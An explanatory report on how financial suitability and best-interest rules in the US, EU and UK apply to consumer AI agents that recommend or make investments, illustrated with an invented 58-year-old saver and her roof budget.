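# Suitability and best-interest rules as design requirements for consumer AI agents

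## The rules, the agents and the example used throughout

Suitability and best-interest rules are financial regulations that require a firm to learn about a client before it recommends or carries out certain transactions, and to act on what it learns. In the United States and the European Union, they apply to stockbrokers, investment advisers and banks that sell investments. Some of the same work is now done by consumer AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on behalf of an individual, such as comparing, ordering, paying or investing. Regulators wrote the rules for firms staffed by people, but some of the requirements translate fairly directly into software. For example, a program can refuse to invest until it has a client's time horizon. Other requirements depend on judgement, and adding a field for the answer is not enough to meet them.

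### Why the law puts duties on intermediaries

Economists call investment funds credence goods, because the buyer has to take their quality on trust. The buyer cannot try a fund out first, and seeing how it performed helps less than one might expect, since a sensible choice can lose a fifth of its value in a bad year and a gamble can gain as much. The buyer also usually knows less than the seller about costs and risks, and the seller often earns more from some products than from others.

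A client who knows little could rely on an expert with nothing to sell, and a client who knows a lot could discount a sales pitch. But a client who knows little and takes advice from someone with something to sell is exposed, even if the adviser is honest. One US rule for brokers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest*, defines a conflict as any interest that might incline a broker, even unconsciously, to give advice that is not disinterested.

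In Regulatory Notice 11-02, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, justified its current rules on the grounds that customers may rely on a firm's expertise. The firm should therefore be responsible for what it recommends, even if no trade follows or it earns no commission. A firm cannot disclaim its responsibilities under the suitability rule, and the notice cites a 2004 decision in which the federal regulator held that a customer's acceptance of a recommendation does not make it suitable.

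A lighter alternative is to disclose the commission to clients and let them decide. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief on AI agents, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have other options. Evaluating a disclosure is harder with an agent, because the user may never see the options the agent passed over.

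But a firm with a duty to gather and weigh facts has to charge for the work, and many people with small savings go without advice. *The Mills Review* (2026), which Sheldon Mills prepared for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice. *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from the Renew Europe group in the European Parliament, reports that more than 70% of EU citizens have never invested in financial products. Neither figure shows that regulation is the cause, but they suggest that the people who would gain if software made tailored advice cheap, or suffer if it made bad advice cheap, are mostly those with no adviser to compare it with.

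### The rules in force in December 2026

FINRA's present Rules 2090 and 2111 replaced two older American rules. Rule 405 of the New York Stock Exchange required firms to know their customers, and Rule 2310 of the National Association of Securities Dealers dealt with suitability. The FINRA rules took effect on 9 July 2012, nine months later than first planned.

FINRA's *2090. Know Your Customer* requires every member firm to use reasonable diligence, from the opening of the account, to know and retain the "essential facts" about every customer. These are the facts the firm needs to service the account, follow any special instructions, understand who has authority to act for the customer, and comply with the law. This duty is separate from the identity checks that firms make against money laundering. The clause on authority is clearly relevant to a customer who lets software place her orders,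 though the rule refers to a "person", and software is not legally a person.

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* applies once a broker recommends a transaction or strategy. The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits the customer, given the client profile, meaning the recorded facts about a client used to make that judgement. In this and other rules, suitability is the requirement that a recommendation or managed investment fit the client's objectives, finances, risk tolerance and, under EU law, knowledge. Since 30 June 2020, Rule 2111 has excluded any recommendation that Regulation Best Interest covers. It therefore no longer governs a broker's advice to an ordinary household, but it still governs recommendations to clients such as companies and pension funds.

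For households, the main rule is now Regulation Best Interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, adopted it on 5 June 2019, according to the SEC's compliance guide, *Regulation Best Interest*, and the Code of Federal Regulations showed no amendment to it as of 12 August 2026. A broker who recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest and may not put the broker's own interest first. The rule supplements this duty with obligations of disclosure, care, conflict management and compliance. The content of a best-interest duty differs between rules. This one applies at the time of the recommendation, with no general duty to monitor the account afterwards, and the rule does not define "best interest".

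The EU's counterpart is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which was adopted in 2014 and has applied since January 2018. It binds investment firms, and banks that provide investment services. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, counts the suitability test in Article 25(2) among the directive's key investor protections. The test covers portfolio management and investment advice, whether independent or not. Advice here means a personal recommendation about a specific transaction that is presented as suitable for the person or based on their circumstances. The firm must learn the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, including their risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. It may recommend, or buy for a managed portfolio, only investments that are suitable for the client in light of that information.

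Article 25(3) applies to the remaining services, chiefly handling orders that clients chose for themselves. It requires a narrower check, called the appropriateness test, in which the firm asks only about knowledge and experience to assess whether the client can understand the product's risks. If the product looks inappropriate, the firm must warn the client, as ESMA explains in its consultation on the subject. Under an exemption known as execution-only, a firm may carry out some orders without assessing suitability or appropriateness, provided it tells the client so and meets other conditions.

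American investment advisers, who typically charge for advice rather than for trades, work under an older and broader duty than brokers do. It rests on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which the Supreme Court read in 1963 as reflecting a fiduciary relationship, in which the adviser owes the client care and loyalty. SEC staff explain in a bulletin on the duty of care that the adviser's duty covers every advisory client and the whole relationship, while Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer.

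Article 25 nearly changed in 2026. A package of amendments called the Retail Investment Strategy would have altered the suitability and appropriateness assessments, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, a law firm's summary. It would also have changed the tests for inducements, which are payments or benefits from third parties that may influence what a firm or its agent recommends. On 12 November the European Parliament rejected the agreement on these investor-protection rules by 15 votes. The file has passed to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, as EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) reports, so the package could still be revived. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a Brussels consultancy's newsletter, described the position on 4 December as "Essentially no Retail Investments Strategy". Firms must still apply the existing wording.

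| Rule | Trigger | Facts required | Standard | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2090 | Opening and keeping an account | Essential facts about the customer and about who may act for the customer | Reasonable diligence | FINRA can discipline the firm |
| FINRA Rule 2111 | A recommendation outside Regulation Best Interest | Investment profile | Reasonable basis to believe the recommendation suitable | The broker may not recommend; FINRA can discipline a breach |
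| Regulation Best Interest | A broker's recommendation to a retail customer | Retail customer investment profile | Best interest of the customer, with the broker's interest not ahead | The broker may not recommend; the SEC or FINRA can act on a breach |
| MiFID II Article 25(2) | Investment advice or portfolio management | Knowledge and experience, finances, objectives | Suitable for this client | The firm may not recommend or make the investment; national supervisors can impose penalties |
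| MiFID II Article 25(3) | Other investment services, unless execution-only | Knowledge and experience | Appropriate to the client's understanding | The firm must warn; the client may still go ahead |
| US adviser's fiduciary duty | An advisory relationship | Enough about the client's finances and objectives to advise | Care and loyalty throughout | The SEC can act on a breach |

Under EU rules, a firm may not recommend a product that fails the suitability test. If a product fails the appropriateness test, the firm warns the client, who can still buy it. An agent that picks an unsuitable fund for its user and then shows a click-through warning is applying the appropriateness test when it should apply the suitability test.

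### What a consumer AI agent does

A chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt. An agent, as Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it, can run on the same language model, but the user gives it a goal and it chooses the steps. It carries them out with outside tools, such as booking sites or stored payment details, and it retains information between sessions. To manage someone's finances, it may ask for login credentials and financial records, from which it can infer things the user never told it, such as financial distress. This is an advantage for a duty that begins with knowing the client, but it is also a privacy problem.

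An agent's developer trains the model and its deployer offers the agent to consumers, though one company may do both. Software has no legal personality and no assets, so any duty that people loosely ascribe to an agent has to fall on one of these companies. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the US Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on both developers and deployers. But the rules above bind brokers, advisers and investment firms, and they cover a technology company only if it does that sort of business. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that require authorisation from those that do not, and many consumers already go outside it for financial advice. Mills reports that around 26% of people in the UK trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, with limited awareness that the formal routes to redress will not apply.

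Mills calls AI a once-in-a-generation chance to close the knowledge gap between clients and firms. The Stanford brief is more pessimistic and predicts that agents will serve the companies that build them unless the law intervenes. The two views concern different kinds of ignorance. An agent can explain a fund's charges faster and more patiently than most people could, but the user can't easily find out whether the fund was ranked first because it was cheap or because its manager pays the deployer.

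Agents also differ in how much they do without asking, which someone chooses when designing or setting up the product. Mills describes this range using five roles for the human, drawing on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues.

- The operator uses AI on demand, for instance to summarise a product's terms.
- The collaborator plans and acts together with the AI. They might compare savings products, with the person refining the search.
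- The consultant's title is easy to misread, because it is the human whom the AI consults. The AI leads, perhaps by building a plan to switch accounts, and asks for preferences. The human still decides.
- The approver signs off key steps, such as an application or a transfer that the AI has prepared.
- The observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits and logs its activity for review.

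The risks change along this range. With an operator, they concern accuracy, such as whether a summary states the fee correctly. With an approver, much depends on how well someone set the permissions beforehand, and with an observer, almost everything does. An agent's mandate is the recorded permission that states what it may do, within what limits and for how long. For an observer, the mandate replaces the separate decisions that a client would otherwise make. Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit the present regulatory framework or public appetite in the UK, and expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first. However, one in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them.

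ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (4 March 2026) suggests that EU securities firms have not gone far in this direction. ESMA and some national supervisors surveyed firms in the third quarter of 2025. About 730 replied (ESMA gives both 728 and 732), and 45% of them had no AI use, even in development. The others reported 836 use cases, of which 429 were in production and most of the rest in development or experimentation. Only a tenth of all use cases were client-facing. About 17% involved agents, which ESMA defines as language models with access to external tools, and most of those served the firms' own staff. Firms classed 5% of all use cases as highly autonomous, with the human "out of the loop", compared with 10% of the agent use cases, or about 14.

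Two of the 836 were robo-advising. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use directly. Two is low for a service that has been on sale for more than a decade. A likely explanation is that many robo-advisers run on fixed rules, which their owners would not report as AI.

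The sample is also unbalanced. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses, Germany ten and Luxembourg five, and at least 63% of the respondents had fewer than 50 staff. Among large firms, 96% used AI or planned to. Mills, writing in July 2026, reports more activity, with more than half of industry respondents piloting or deploying agents, though mostly in a limited scope and under human oversight. A survey of firms provides little information about agents that consumers bring from elsewhere, which may turn out to be more important.

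### Ana

This report uses the example of Ana, an invented saver whose circumstances would raise the same questions for an American broker or a European investment firm. She is 58, has $40,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month. Her house will need a new $15,000 roof in 18 months. She has never invested. She tells her agent that she is "fine with high risk" and wants her savings to grow.

The roof takes $15,000. A reserve of three months' spending takes another $9,000. That leaves

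$40,000 − $15,000 − $9,000 = $16,000

free for long-term investment. The three months are a common rule of thumb, and none of the rules above prescribes it; with six months in reserve the free sum would shrink to $7,000. On the three-month assumption, 60% of Ana's money already has a job to do.

An agent that took her instruction literally would apply it to the whole $40,000. Her instruction describes how much risk she is willing to take, but it doesn't change how much she could lose and still pay the roofer. Even her willingness is unclear, because someone who has never watched an investment fall may mean something different by "high risk" than a fund manager does. The agent also has no information about her income, her debts, her tax position, when she hopes to retire or whether she has a pension. A competent human adviser would ask about most of these at the first meeting.

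How much harm the remark about risk can do depends on Ana's role. As an operator, she might ask the agent what a share fund is, then decide for herself whether to choose one. As a consultant, she would see a proposed fund and amount, and might then think of the roof. As an approver, she would see the completed order and choose whether to approve it. As an observer, she might have given her instruction once, in the spring, and the agent would have been buying ever since, with nobody checking orders before they go out. The $15,000 for the roof would then be safe only if the mandate excludes it from what the agent can use.

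## Deciding which duty an agent's action triggers

A company owes the user much less when its software explains what a fund is than when its software picks the fund. The first step in checking an agent's action against a suitability rule is therefore to establish which rule, if any, the action triggers. Most of what an agent does with investments falls into four categories: giving information, making a personal recommendation, carrying out an order that the user chose (which can qualify as execution-only), and choosing and trading investments without asking, which lawyers call discretionary management. Only personal recommendations and discretionary management bring the full suitability or best-interest duty.

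### A procedure for sorting actions

No rule lays down a single procedure for this, but the American and European tests depend on much the same facts. A deployer could program its agent to work through them before each action:

1. Does the action concern a security or another financial instrument? Moving money between savings accounts usually does not, and other rules govern it.
2. Has anyone picked a particular investment or investment strategy? If not, the agent is giving information.
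3. Who picked the investment and the amount, judging by the whole exchange and not only the last message? If the user picked both, the agent is executing an order, and the deployer must check the conditions for execution-only service.
4. If the agent picked either, will the user approve this particular order before it goes out? If she will, the agent is making a recommendation. If she won't, it is exercising discretion.

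Approval is the easiest of these facts to audit, because an auditor can check the log for an approval dated before the trade. Deciding who picked the investment takes more judgement. Suppose an agent lists three funds and describes one warmly, and the user takes that one. The user made the final choice, but the agent largely determined it. A cautious deployer would treat an investment as the agent's pick unless the log shows that the user brought it up. Under that default, the agent will sometimes question people who only wanted to place an order, but this does less harm than skipping the questions for someone who needed them.

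The procedure classifies the action, but it doesn't settle whether the rule binds the company behind the agent. That depends on the regulatory perimeter, which is the source of most of the uncertainty.

### Recommendations and advisers in US law

Neither FINRA nor the SEC has a bright-line definition of "recommendation". Under the objective test in FINRA's Regulatory Notice 11-02, a communication is a recommendation if a reasonable person would view it, given its content, context and presentation, as a suggestion to act, or refrain from acting, on a security or strategy. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it kept FINRA's approach and named two factors: whether the communication could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and whether it would influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a firm tailors a message to one customer,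 the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation. Several messages that would not be recommendations individually can together amount to one. FINRA also stated that it makes no difference whether a person or a computer program initiates the communication.

The most useful examples come from Notice to Members 01-23, which FINRA's predecessor issued in 2001 and which covers the websites of online brokers. In the regulator's view, a tool makes a recommendation when it takes a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and returns a list of specific securities to buy, but not when it lets customers search and sort funds by their own criteria. A language model does roughly what the first tool does when someone tells it about herself and asks for a fund.

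Regulation Best Interest also requires a "retail customer", meaning a natural person, or that person's non-professional legal representative, who receives a recommendation from a broker and uses it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Ana easily qualifies. For agents, the more important condition is that the recommendation comes from a broker, since the rule does not cover trades a customer chooses on her own or at someone else's suggestion.

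The Investment Advisers Act applies more broadly. It defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition excludes a broker whose advice is solely incidental to brokerage and earns no special compensation. In 2019 the SEC took the view that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is more than incidental, so a broker whose agent ran Ana's portfolio would generally owe her an adviser's fiduciary duty. The definition does not require a human adviser, and a monthly subscription could well count as compensation.

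The developer of a general-purpose assistant might try to rely on the exclusion for publishers of a bona fide newspaper or financial publication of general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Lowe v. SEC*, in 1985. Christopher Lowe had kept selling investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his registration as an adviser following several criminal convictions. The court held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion because they offered every subscriber the same impersonal commentary, rather than advice attuned to a particular client's needs. Although they came out irregularly, the court counted their circulation as regular because nothing suggested that Lowe timed issues to specific market activity. An assistant that explains index funds in the same terms to everybody resembles Lowe's newsletter, while one that tailors its advice to Ana, who is 58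 and has $40,000, looks much more like a personal adviser, although the justices had no reason to consider software that writes a new answer for each reader.

### Personal recommendations and execution-only orders in EU law

The EU definition is tighter, which makes it easier to turn into a checklist. Under Article 9 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which supplements MiFID II, a personal recommendation has these elements:

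- The recipient is an investor, a potential investor or an agent for one.
- The firm presents the recommendation as suitable for that person, or bases it on the person's circumstances.
- It is a recommendation to take a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular financial instrument, or exercising a right that the instrument carries.
- The firm does not issue it exclusively to the public.

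Investment advice under MiFID II must concern a particular instrument, while the American rules also cover recommendations of an investment strategy. If an American broker's agent tells Ana to put most of her money into shares without naming any, the broker has probably recommended a strategy. Under MiFID II the same statement is generic advice, so the suitability test does not yet apply. An agent that serves both markets needs either two thresholds or the stricter one.

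Discretionary management is easier to recognise. MiFID II calls it portfolio management and defines it as managing portfolios client by client, at the firm's discretion, under a mandate from the client. The suitability test applies to each decision to trade, even if no one presents the trade to the client as advice.

Execution-only service is the lightest category, and Article 25(4) attaches conditions to it. The firm may only execute orders or receive and transmit them, and may not lend the client money for the trade beyond existing credit limits. The product must be non-complex, such as a listed share, an ordinary bond or a unit in a non-structured UCITS (UCITS are the EU's standard type of regulated retail fund). The firm must provide the service at the client's initiative, comply with its duties on conflicts of interest, and clearly warn the client that it will not assess appropriateness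 and that she loses the corresponding protection. If an order does not meet these conditions, the firm must run the appropriateness test.

The client's initiative is harder to establish than the other conditions, which an auditor can check by comparing the product with a list and looking for the warning in the log. According to a recital to the directive, a client does not act on her own initiative if she is responding to a personalised communication, from the firm or on its behalf, that invites her into a specific instrument or transaction or is meant to influence her towards one. A client who responds to a general advertisement still acts on her own initiative. If the agent sends Ana a chat message that mentions her savings and names a fund, her order probably no longer counts as her own initiative, even if she types it herself a week later. The agent therefore needs a record of what it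 has already suggested to her, and the deployer has to keep that record after she closes the chat window.

### Targeted support

The UK has kept its own version of these tests since leaving the EU, and it has added a tier between guidance and full advice. Guidance gives information or narrows the options, while regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on individual circumstances. The new tier, targeted support, became available in April 2026 and lets an authorised firm make a recommendation about pensions or investments to a group of consumers with common characteristics. The firm defines the group and the recommendation in advance, then checks whether a customer belongs to the group without assessing her whole position.

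This suits software fairly well. The deployer can fix the questions and the wording of each suggestion, and an auditor can test whether the agent ever departs from them. The weak point is the choice of characteristics that define a group. A firm might define one as people who have never invested and hold more than six months' spending in cash, and suggest that they put the excess in a diversified fund. Ana spends $3,000 a month, so six months' spending is $18,000 and her excess is $22,000. If she invests the excess and later pays $15,000 for the roof, she has $3,000 left, or one month's spending. An additional question about large bills in the next few years would have kept her out of the group.

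A language model also creates the opposite problem. If Ana mentions the roof unprompted and the agent adjusts its suggestion to account for it, the firm may have unintentionally moved from targeted support into full advice. Mills observes that general-purpose models can already tailor recommendations to one person's data, which goes further than targeted support allows. Authorised firms complain that they are not allowed to do the same. Mills suggests that the FCA might later let firms use AI on a more individual basis if the technology becomes more capable and the risk of error falls.

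### Ana's four requests

The table shows the result of applying the procedure to four versions of Ana's request, assuming that the deployer is a firm subject to the rules and that nothing earlier in the conversation changes the answer.

| Ana's request | Category | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is an index fund?" | Information | No recommendation | No personal recommendation |
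| "Which fund should I buy?" | Personal recommendation | Regulation Best Interest for a broker; fiduciary duty for an adviser | Suitability test |
| "Buy $5,000 of this fund" (she names it) | Execution of an order | No recommendation, so no best-interest duty | Execution-only if the conditions hold; otherwise the appropriateness test |
| "Manage my savings" | Discretionary management | Adviser's fiduciary duty | Suitability test |

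Real conversations can move between the rows. Ana might ask what an index fund is and receive an explanation that ends with an example, a named fund "popular with people approaching retirement". She replies, "Fine, put $5,000 in that." Together, these messages amount to a recommendation that she accepted, but a classifier that reads one message at a time will label the first exchange as information and the second as execution-only, and nobody will ask about her circumstances. The classifier therefore has to read the whole history, and testers should include conversations that drift in this way.

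Suppose she orders $30,000 of a named share fund, having told the agent about the roof last month. The execution-only rules allow the agent to place the order. A decent human broker would probably mention the roof first, and the agent could easily do the same. But FINRA's test covers suggestions to refrain from acting, so a firm might reasonably worry that a warning would turn a simple order into a recommendation, with all the duties that follow. A deployer can reduce this risk by having the agent repeat the fact she supplied ("You told me you expect to pay $15,000 for a roof in 18 months") rather than advise her ("You shouldn't buy this fund"). Lawyers could still disagree about whether many statements between these two count as advice.

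In the last version, "savings" is ambiguous. The securities rules cover only the choice of a fund for $16,000, not the decision to keep the other $24,000 in a deposit account. The split determines how much she can lose, so a deployer that applied the suitability test only to the fund would leave out the most important choice.

### When the assistant chooses and the broker sees an order

In each of those examples, one firm both talks to Ana and handles her trade. Many consumers will use a general-purpose assistant from a technology company and connect it to an account at a broker. If Ana does this, the assistant picks a fund and sends the order. The broker receives an order from Ana's account for a fund it never mentioned, and its systems treat the order as self-directed.

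Some brokerage platforms already let customers connect third-party agents to their trading accounts. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the US Congress wrote to the SEC's chairman about these platforms on 23 June 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the lawmakers' questions followed the arrival of AI trading tools at Robinhood, a retail broker. According to the letter, the platforms state in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents, and may not guarantee that the agents' output is suitable. They also acknowledge that agents may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information.

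Each company has a plausible argument that the duty is not its own. The broker made no recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest does not apply to it. In the EU, it can also claim that the order came at the client's initiative, because the message that influenced her was not sent by the broker or on its behalf. The assistant's developer will say that it sells a general tool and doesn't deal in securities. If both arguments succeed, Ana has received a personal recommendation, but neither company was required to ask her about the roof.

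The broker's argument is the better of the two, at least while the broker has no commercial tie to the assistant. A referral fee would weaken it, because a suggestion the broker paid for begins to look like one made on its behalf. A broker that steers customers towards a particular trading agent may also be recommending an investment strategy. The developer's argument depends on the company not being an adviser, and the text of the Advisers Act supports that less than the industry's practice might suggest. A business that gives tailored advice about securities and charges for its service fits the definition of an adviser fairly well. Foster and Sherman describe AI firms as operating so far "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", but that leaves open whether the law permits it.

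### Where regulators place the boundary

UK regulators have gone further than American ones in addressing the developer's argument. Under the UK's activity-based perimeter, a company needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity in relation to a specified product by way of business. Mills notes that this applies whether the company is a bank, a technology firm or a dentist. He considers this approach broadly sound, but he worries that general-purpose assistants influence financial decisions without clearly carrying on any specified activity, and that referral fees and paid placement could become established before there is adequate oversight.

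Mills's first priority recommendation is therefore that the FCA review general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months of his July 2026 report. The review would examine how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend that the government move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills also wants intermediate tools, such as the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury have a specific activity regulated without requiring full authorisation of everyone who does it. That could suit an assistant whose developer does not want to become a financial adviser.

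Mills expects the risk of regulatory arbitrage to grow as agents become more autonomous. The risk can grow even though an agent that manages a portfolio unasked is easier to classify than one that chats about funds, because autonomy also makes it harder to tell which firm is responsible, particularly when the model, the interface and the account come from three different companies.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator, Ofcom. On 30 October 2026, the four regulators issued *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, they sent the Chancellor and other ministers a letter setting out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026).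 *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

The FCA published its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator told companies that describing themselves as technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. Some products will need it at launch and others will come to need it later. Stan draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. This is a good rule of thumb for payments and trades, but it is too lenient for advice, which can need authorisation even if the agent never moves money. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice among the activities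 that may require authorisation, along with payment services, financial promotions and credit broking. The FCA conceded that language models' use of personal context can complicate these questions.

According to Albu, the FCA also expects regulated firms that deal with agents to work out how to establish that they are dealing with one, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. These expectations make it harder for a British broker to treat every incoming order as if Ana had typed it, but they do not oblige the broker to assess whether the order suits her. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and had given examples of good and poor practice.

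American regulators have offered principles and requests for comment. In February 2026, the director of the SEC's investment management division asked the fund industry how securities law should deal with AI, according to Tunstall's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that by October the message to advisers was not to wait for guidance. In May, SEC Chairman Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. That settles the case of a broker with its own agent, but not the case of an agent the customer brings, which the broker can say it never deployed.

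The SEC staff's closest statement on when software needs a licence concerns a neighbouring field, crypto securities. On 13 April 2026, they addressed whether providers of certain interfaces for preparing trades in these securities must register as brokers. SIFMA's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026), a comment from the securities industry's trade association, raised concerns about the staff statement's process and substance. Atkins wants the Commission to look further at how the definitions of broker and dealer apply in this field, possibly through exemptions. Foster and Sherman asked directly when an AI agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether a customer's use of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any duty. They requested answers by 31 July.

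FINRA's guidance is consistent with the chairman's remarks. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from 2024, FINRA reminded member firms that its rules are technologically neutral and apply when those firms use generative AI. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, it warned them about agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority. But FINRA can discipline only its members and the people associated with them, so it cannot discipline a technology company that is not a broker.

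The UK and US differ more in what regulators have announced than in what the law covers. A US developer whose assistant recommends funds to individuals has no assurance that it falls outside the Advisers Act, while a UK developer now has a public warning that it may be within the scope of UK financial regulation.

### Why agency law does not fill the gap

Ana's software does not owe her a fiduciary duty under the common law of agency, even if it is called her agent. A legal agent owes its principal loyalty regardless of what the securities rules provide, but software does not meet the legal definition. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons, in which one agrees that the other will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Software is not a person and cannot consent.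 The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The developer is a legal person, but it has usually agreed only to sell access to a tool, often on terms that disclaim any advisory role. Ana can direct the tool's task, but she doesn't control the company, which can change the model without asking her. If a deployer promises to manage her money in her interest, however, a court could well find that it took on a fiduciary's role. The duty then comes from the company's undertaking, or from a statute such as the Advisers Act, whether or not the product is called an "agent".

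Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law more useful for diagnosing problems than as a source of ready-made duties. AI agents raise the same problems as human ones. They have information the principal lacks, they exercise discretion, their loyalty is uncertain, and they may delegate to others. A principal can manage a human agent by offering a share of the gains, monitoring the work, or suing, but these remedies work poorly on software. It has no use for a commission and no assets to lose, and it may act too fast and too opaquely to monitor. Kolt concludes that governance needs new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' conduct visible and to assign liability for it.

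Treating software as an instrument also means that if Ana's assistant buys the wrong fund while acting within the authority she gave it, the broker can normally hold her to the trade as if she had placed the order herself.

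## Finding out the client's circumstances

An agent that recommends investments to Ana, or manages them for her, needs a client profile. The American and European rules largely agree on what belongs in it, but differ more on what a firm must do when a fact is missing. Missing facts need particular care in software, because a language model can write a fluent recommendation from an almost empty profile.

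### The facts each rule requires

FINRA's Rule 2090 covers every account, including those where the broker never recommends anything. A broker that receives orders from Ana's outside assistant must therefore still learn who may act for her and retain that information. For an agent, the "essential facts" become a few fields: the account holder, anyone else who may give instructions, standing instructions such as "never sell the shares my mother left me", and the limits of the agent's own authority. An auditor can check these fields against the account documents, but they don't show whether a fund suits Ana.

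FINRA Rule 2111 lists nine factors about the customer, from age to risk tolerance, and the SEC's Regulation Best Interest repeats them. Both rules also cover any other information the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. The EU's list is in Articles 54 and 55 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253* added the client's sustainability preferences from 2 August 2022.

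| Subject | Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest | Articles 54 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Financial situation and needs; other investments | Source and extent of regular income; liquid assets, investments and property; regular financial commitments |
| Aims | Investment objectives | Purpose of the investment |
| Timing | Time horizon; liquidity needs | How long the client wishes to hold the investment |
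| Risk | Risk tolerance | Preferences on risk-taking; risk tolerance; ability to bear losses |
| Knowledge and experience | Investment experience | Familiar services and products; nature, volume, frequency and period of past trades; education and profession |
| Personal facts | Age; tax status | Not listed |
| Sustainability | Not listed | Sustainability preferences |
| Other | Anything the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation | Not listed |

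Both lists allow some items to be left out. The EU firm must collect the information it needs to judge whether the transaction is suitable. Under Rule 2111, the broker must use reasonable diligence to obtain information on all nine factors, but may omit a factor if it documents specifically why that factor is irrelevant.

In its published answers on the rule, FINRA gives liquidity needs as an example of a factor a firm might leave out, for customers to whom it will recommend only liquid securities. Leaving it out could hurt Ana. A share fund is liquid because she could sell it on any working day, but if the market has fallen by a third when the roofer's bill arrives, the sale won't raise enough to pay it. An agent that skips the liquidity question therefore has to find out about the roof by asking about her time horizon.

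The European list has the same gap, because it mentions regular financial commitments and a new roof is a one-off expense. An agent that asked only about monthly outgoings would record $3,000 and miss the roof. Asking how long she can leave the money invested might bring it up, but asking directly about large bills in the next few years is more reliable. In the US, the SEC staff bulletin *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations* adds current income, debts and marital status to the facts a firm should generally seek.

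In November, the European Parliament rejected a package that would have let advisers recommend diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products without assessing the client's investment knowledge, according to Citibank's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized* (2026). The vote was 300 to 286, according to dpa's report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*. A broad index fund is the kind of product the drafters had in mind, so an agent that advises Ana on one in the EU must still ask what she knows about investing.

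The firm has to assess Ana's own knowledge. Article 54 makes an exception when another natural person represents the client, in which case the firm assesses the representative's knowledge and experience but the client's own finances and objectives. Software is not a natural person, so a deployer can't use this exception to assess the model in Ana's place. If she asks an outside assistant to fill in her bank's questionnaire, it will probably answer the knowledge questions correctly, and the bank will record her as an experienced investor even though she has never bought a share.

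### A source, a date and a status for every fact

Under Article 55, a firm may rely on a client's information unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. FINRA takes a similar position and says a broker may need more than the customer's word if, for example, the broker's questions were confusing or misleading, the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or other red flags suggest an error. Diminished capacity is hard for software to recognize. An agent might notice that someone has asked the same question four times in a week, but a trained person should decide what that means, so the deployer needs a way to refer such cases to one.

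A firm probably "ought to know" more when its agent has access to more information. A human adviser who meets Ana once a year knows little beyond her answers, but an agent with access to her email may have processed the roofer's quotation. If the quotation was for $22,000 and her profile still shows $15,000, a supervisor could fairly argue that the deployer ought to have known the profile was wrong. The deployer has to decide which sources feed the profile and document that decision, because telling the model to consider all available information will not solve the problem.

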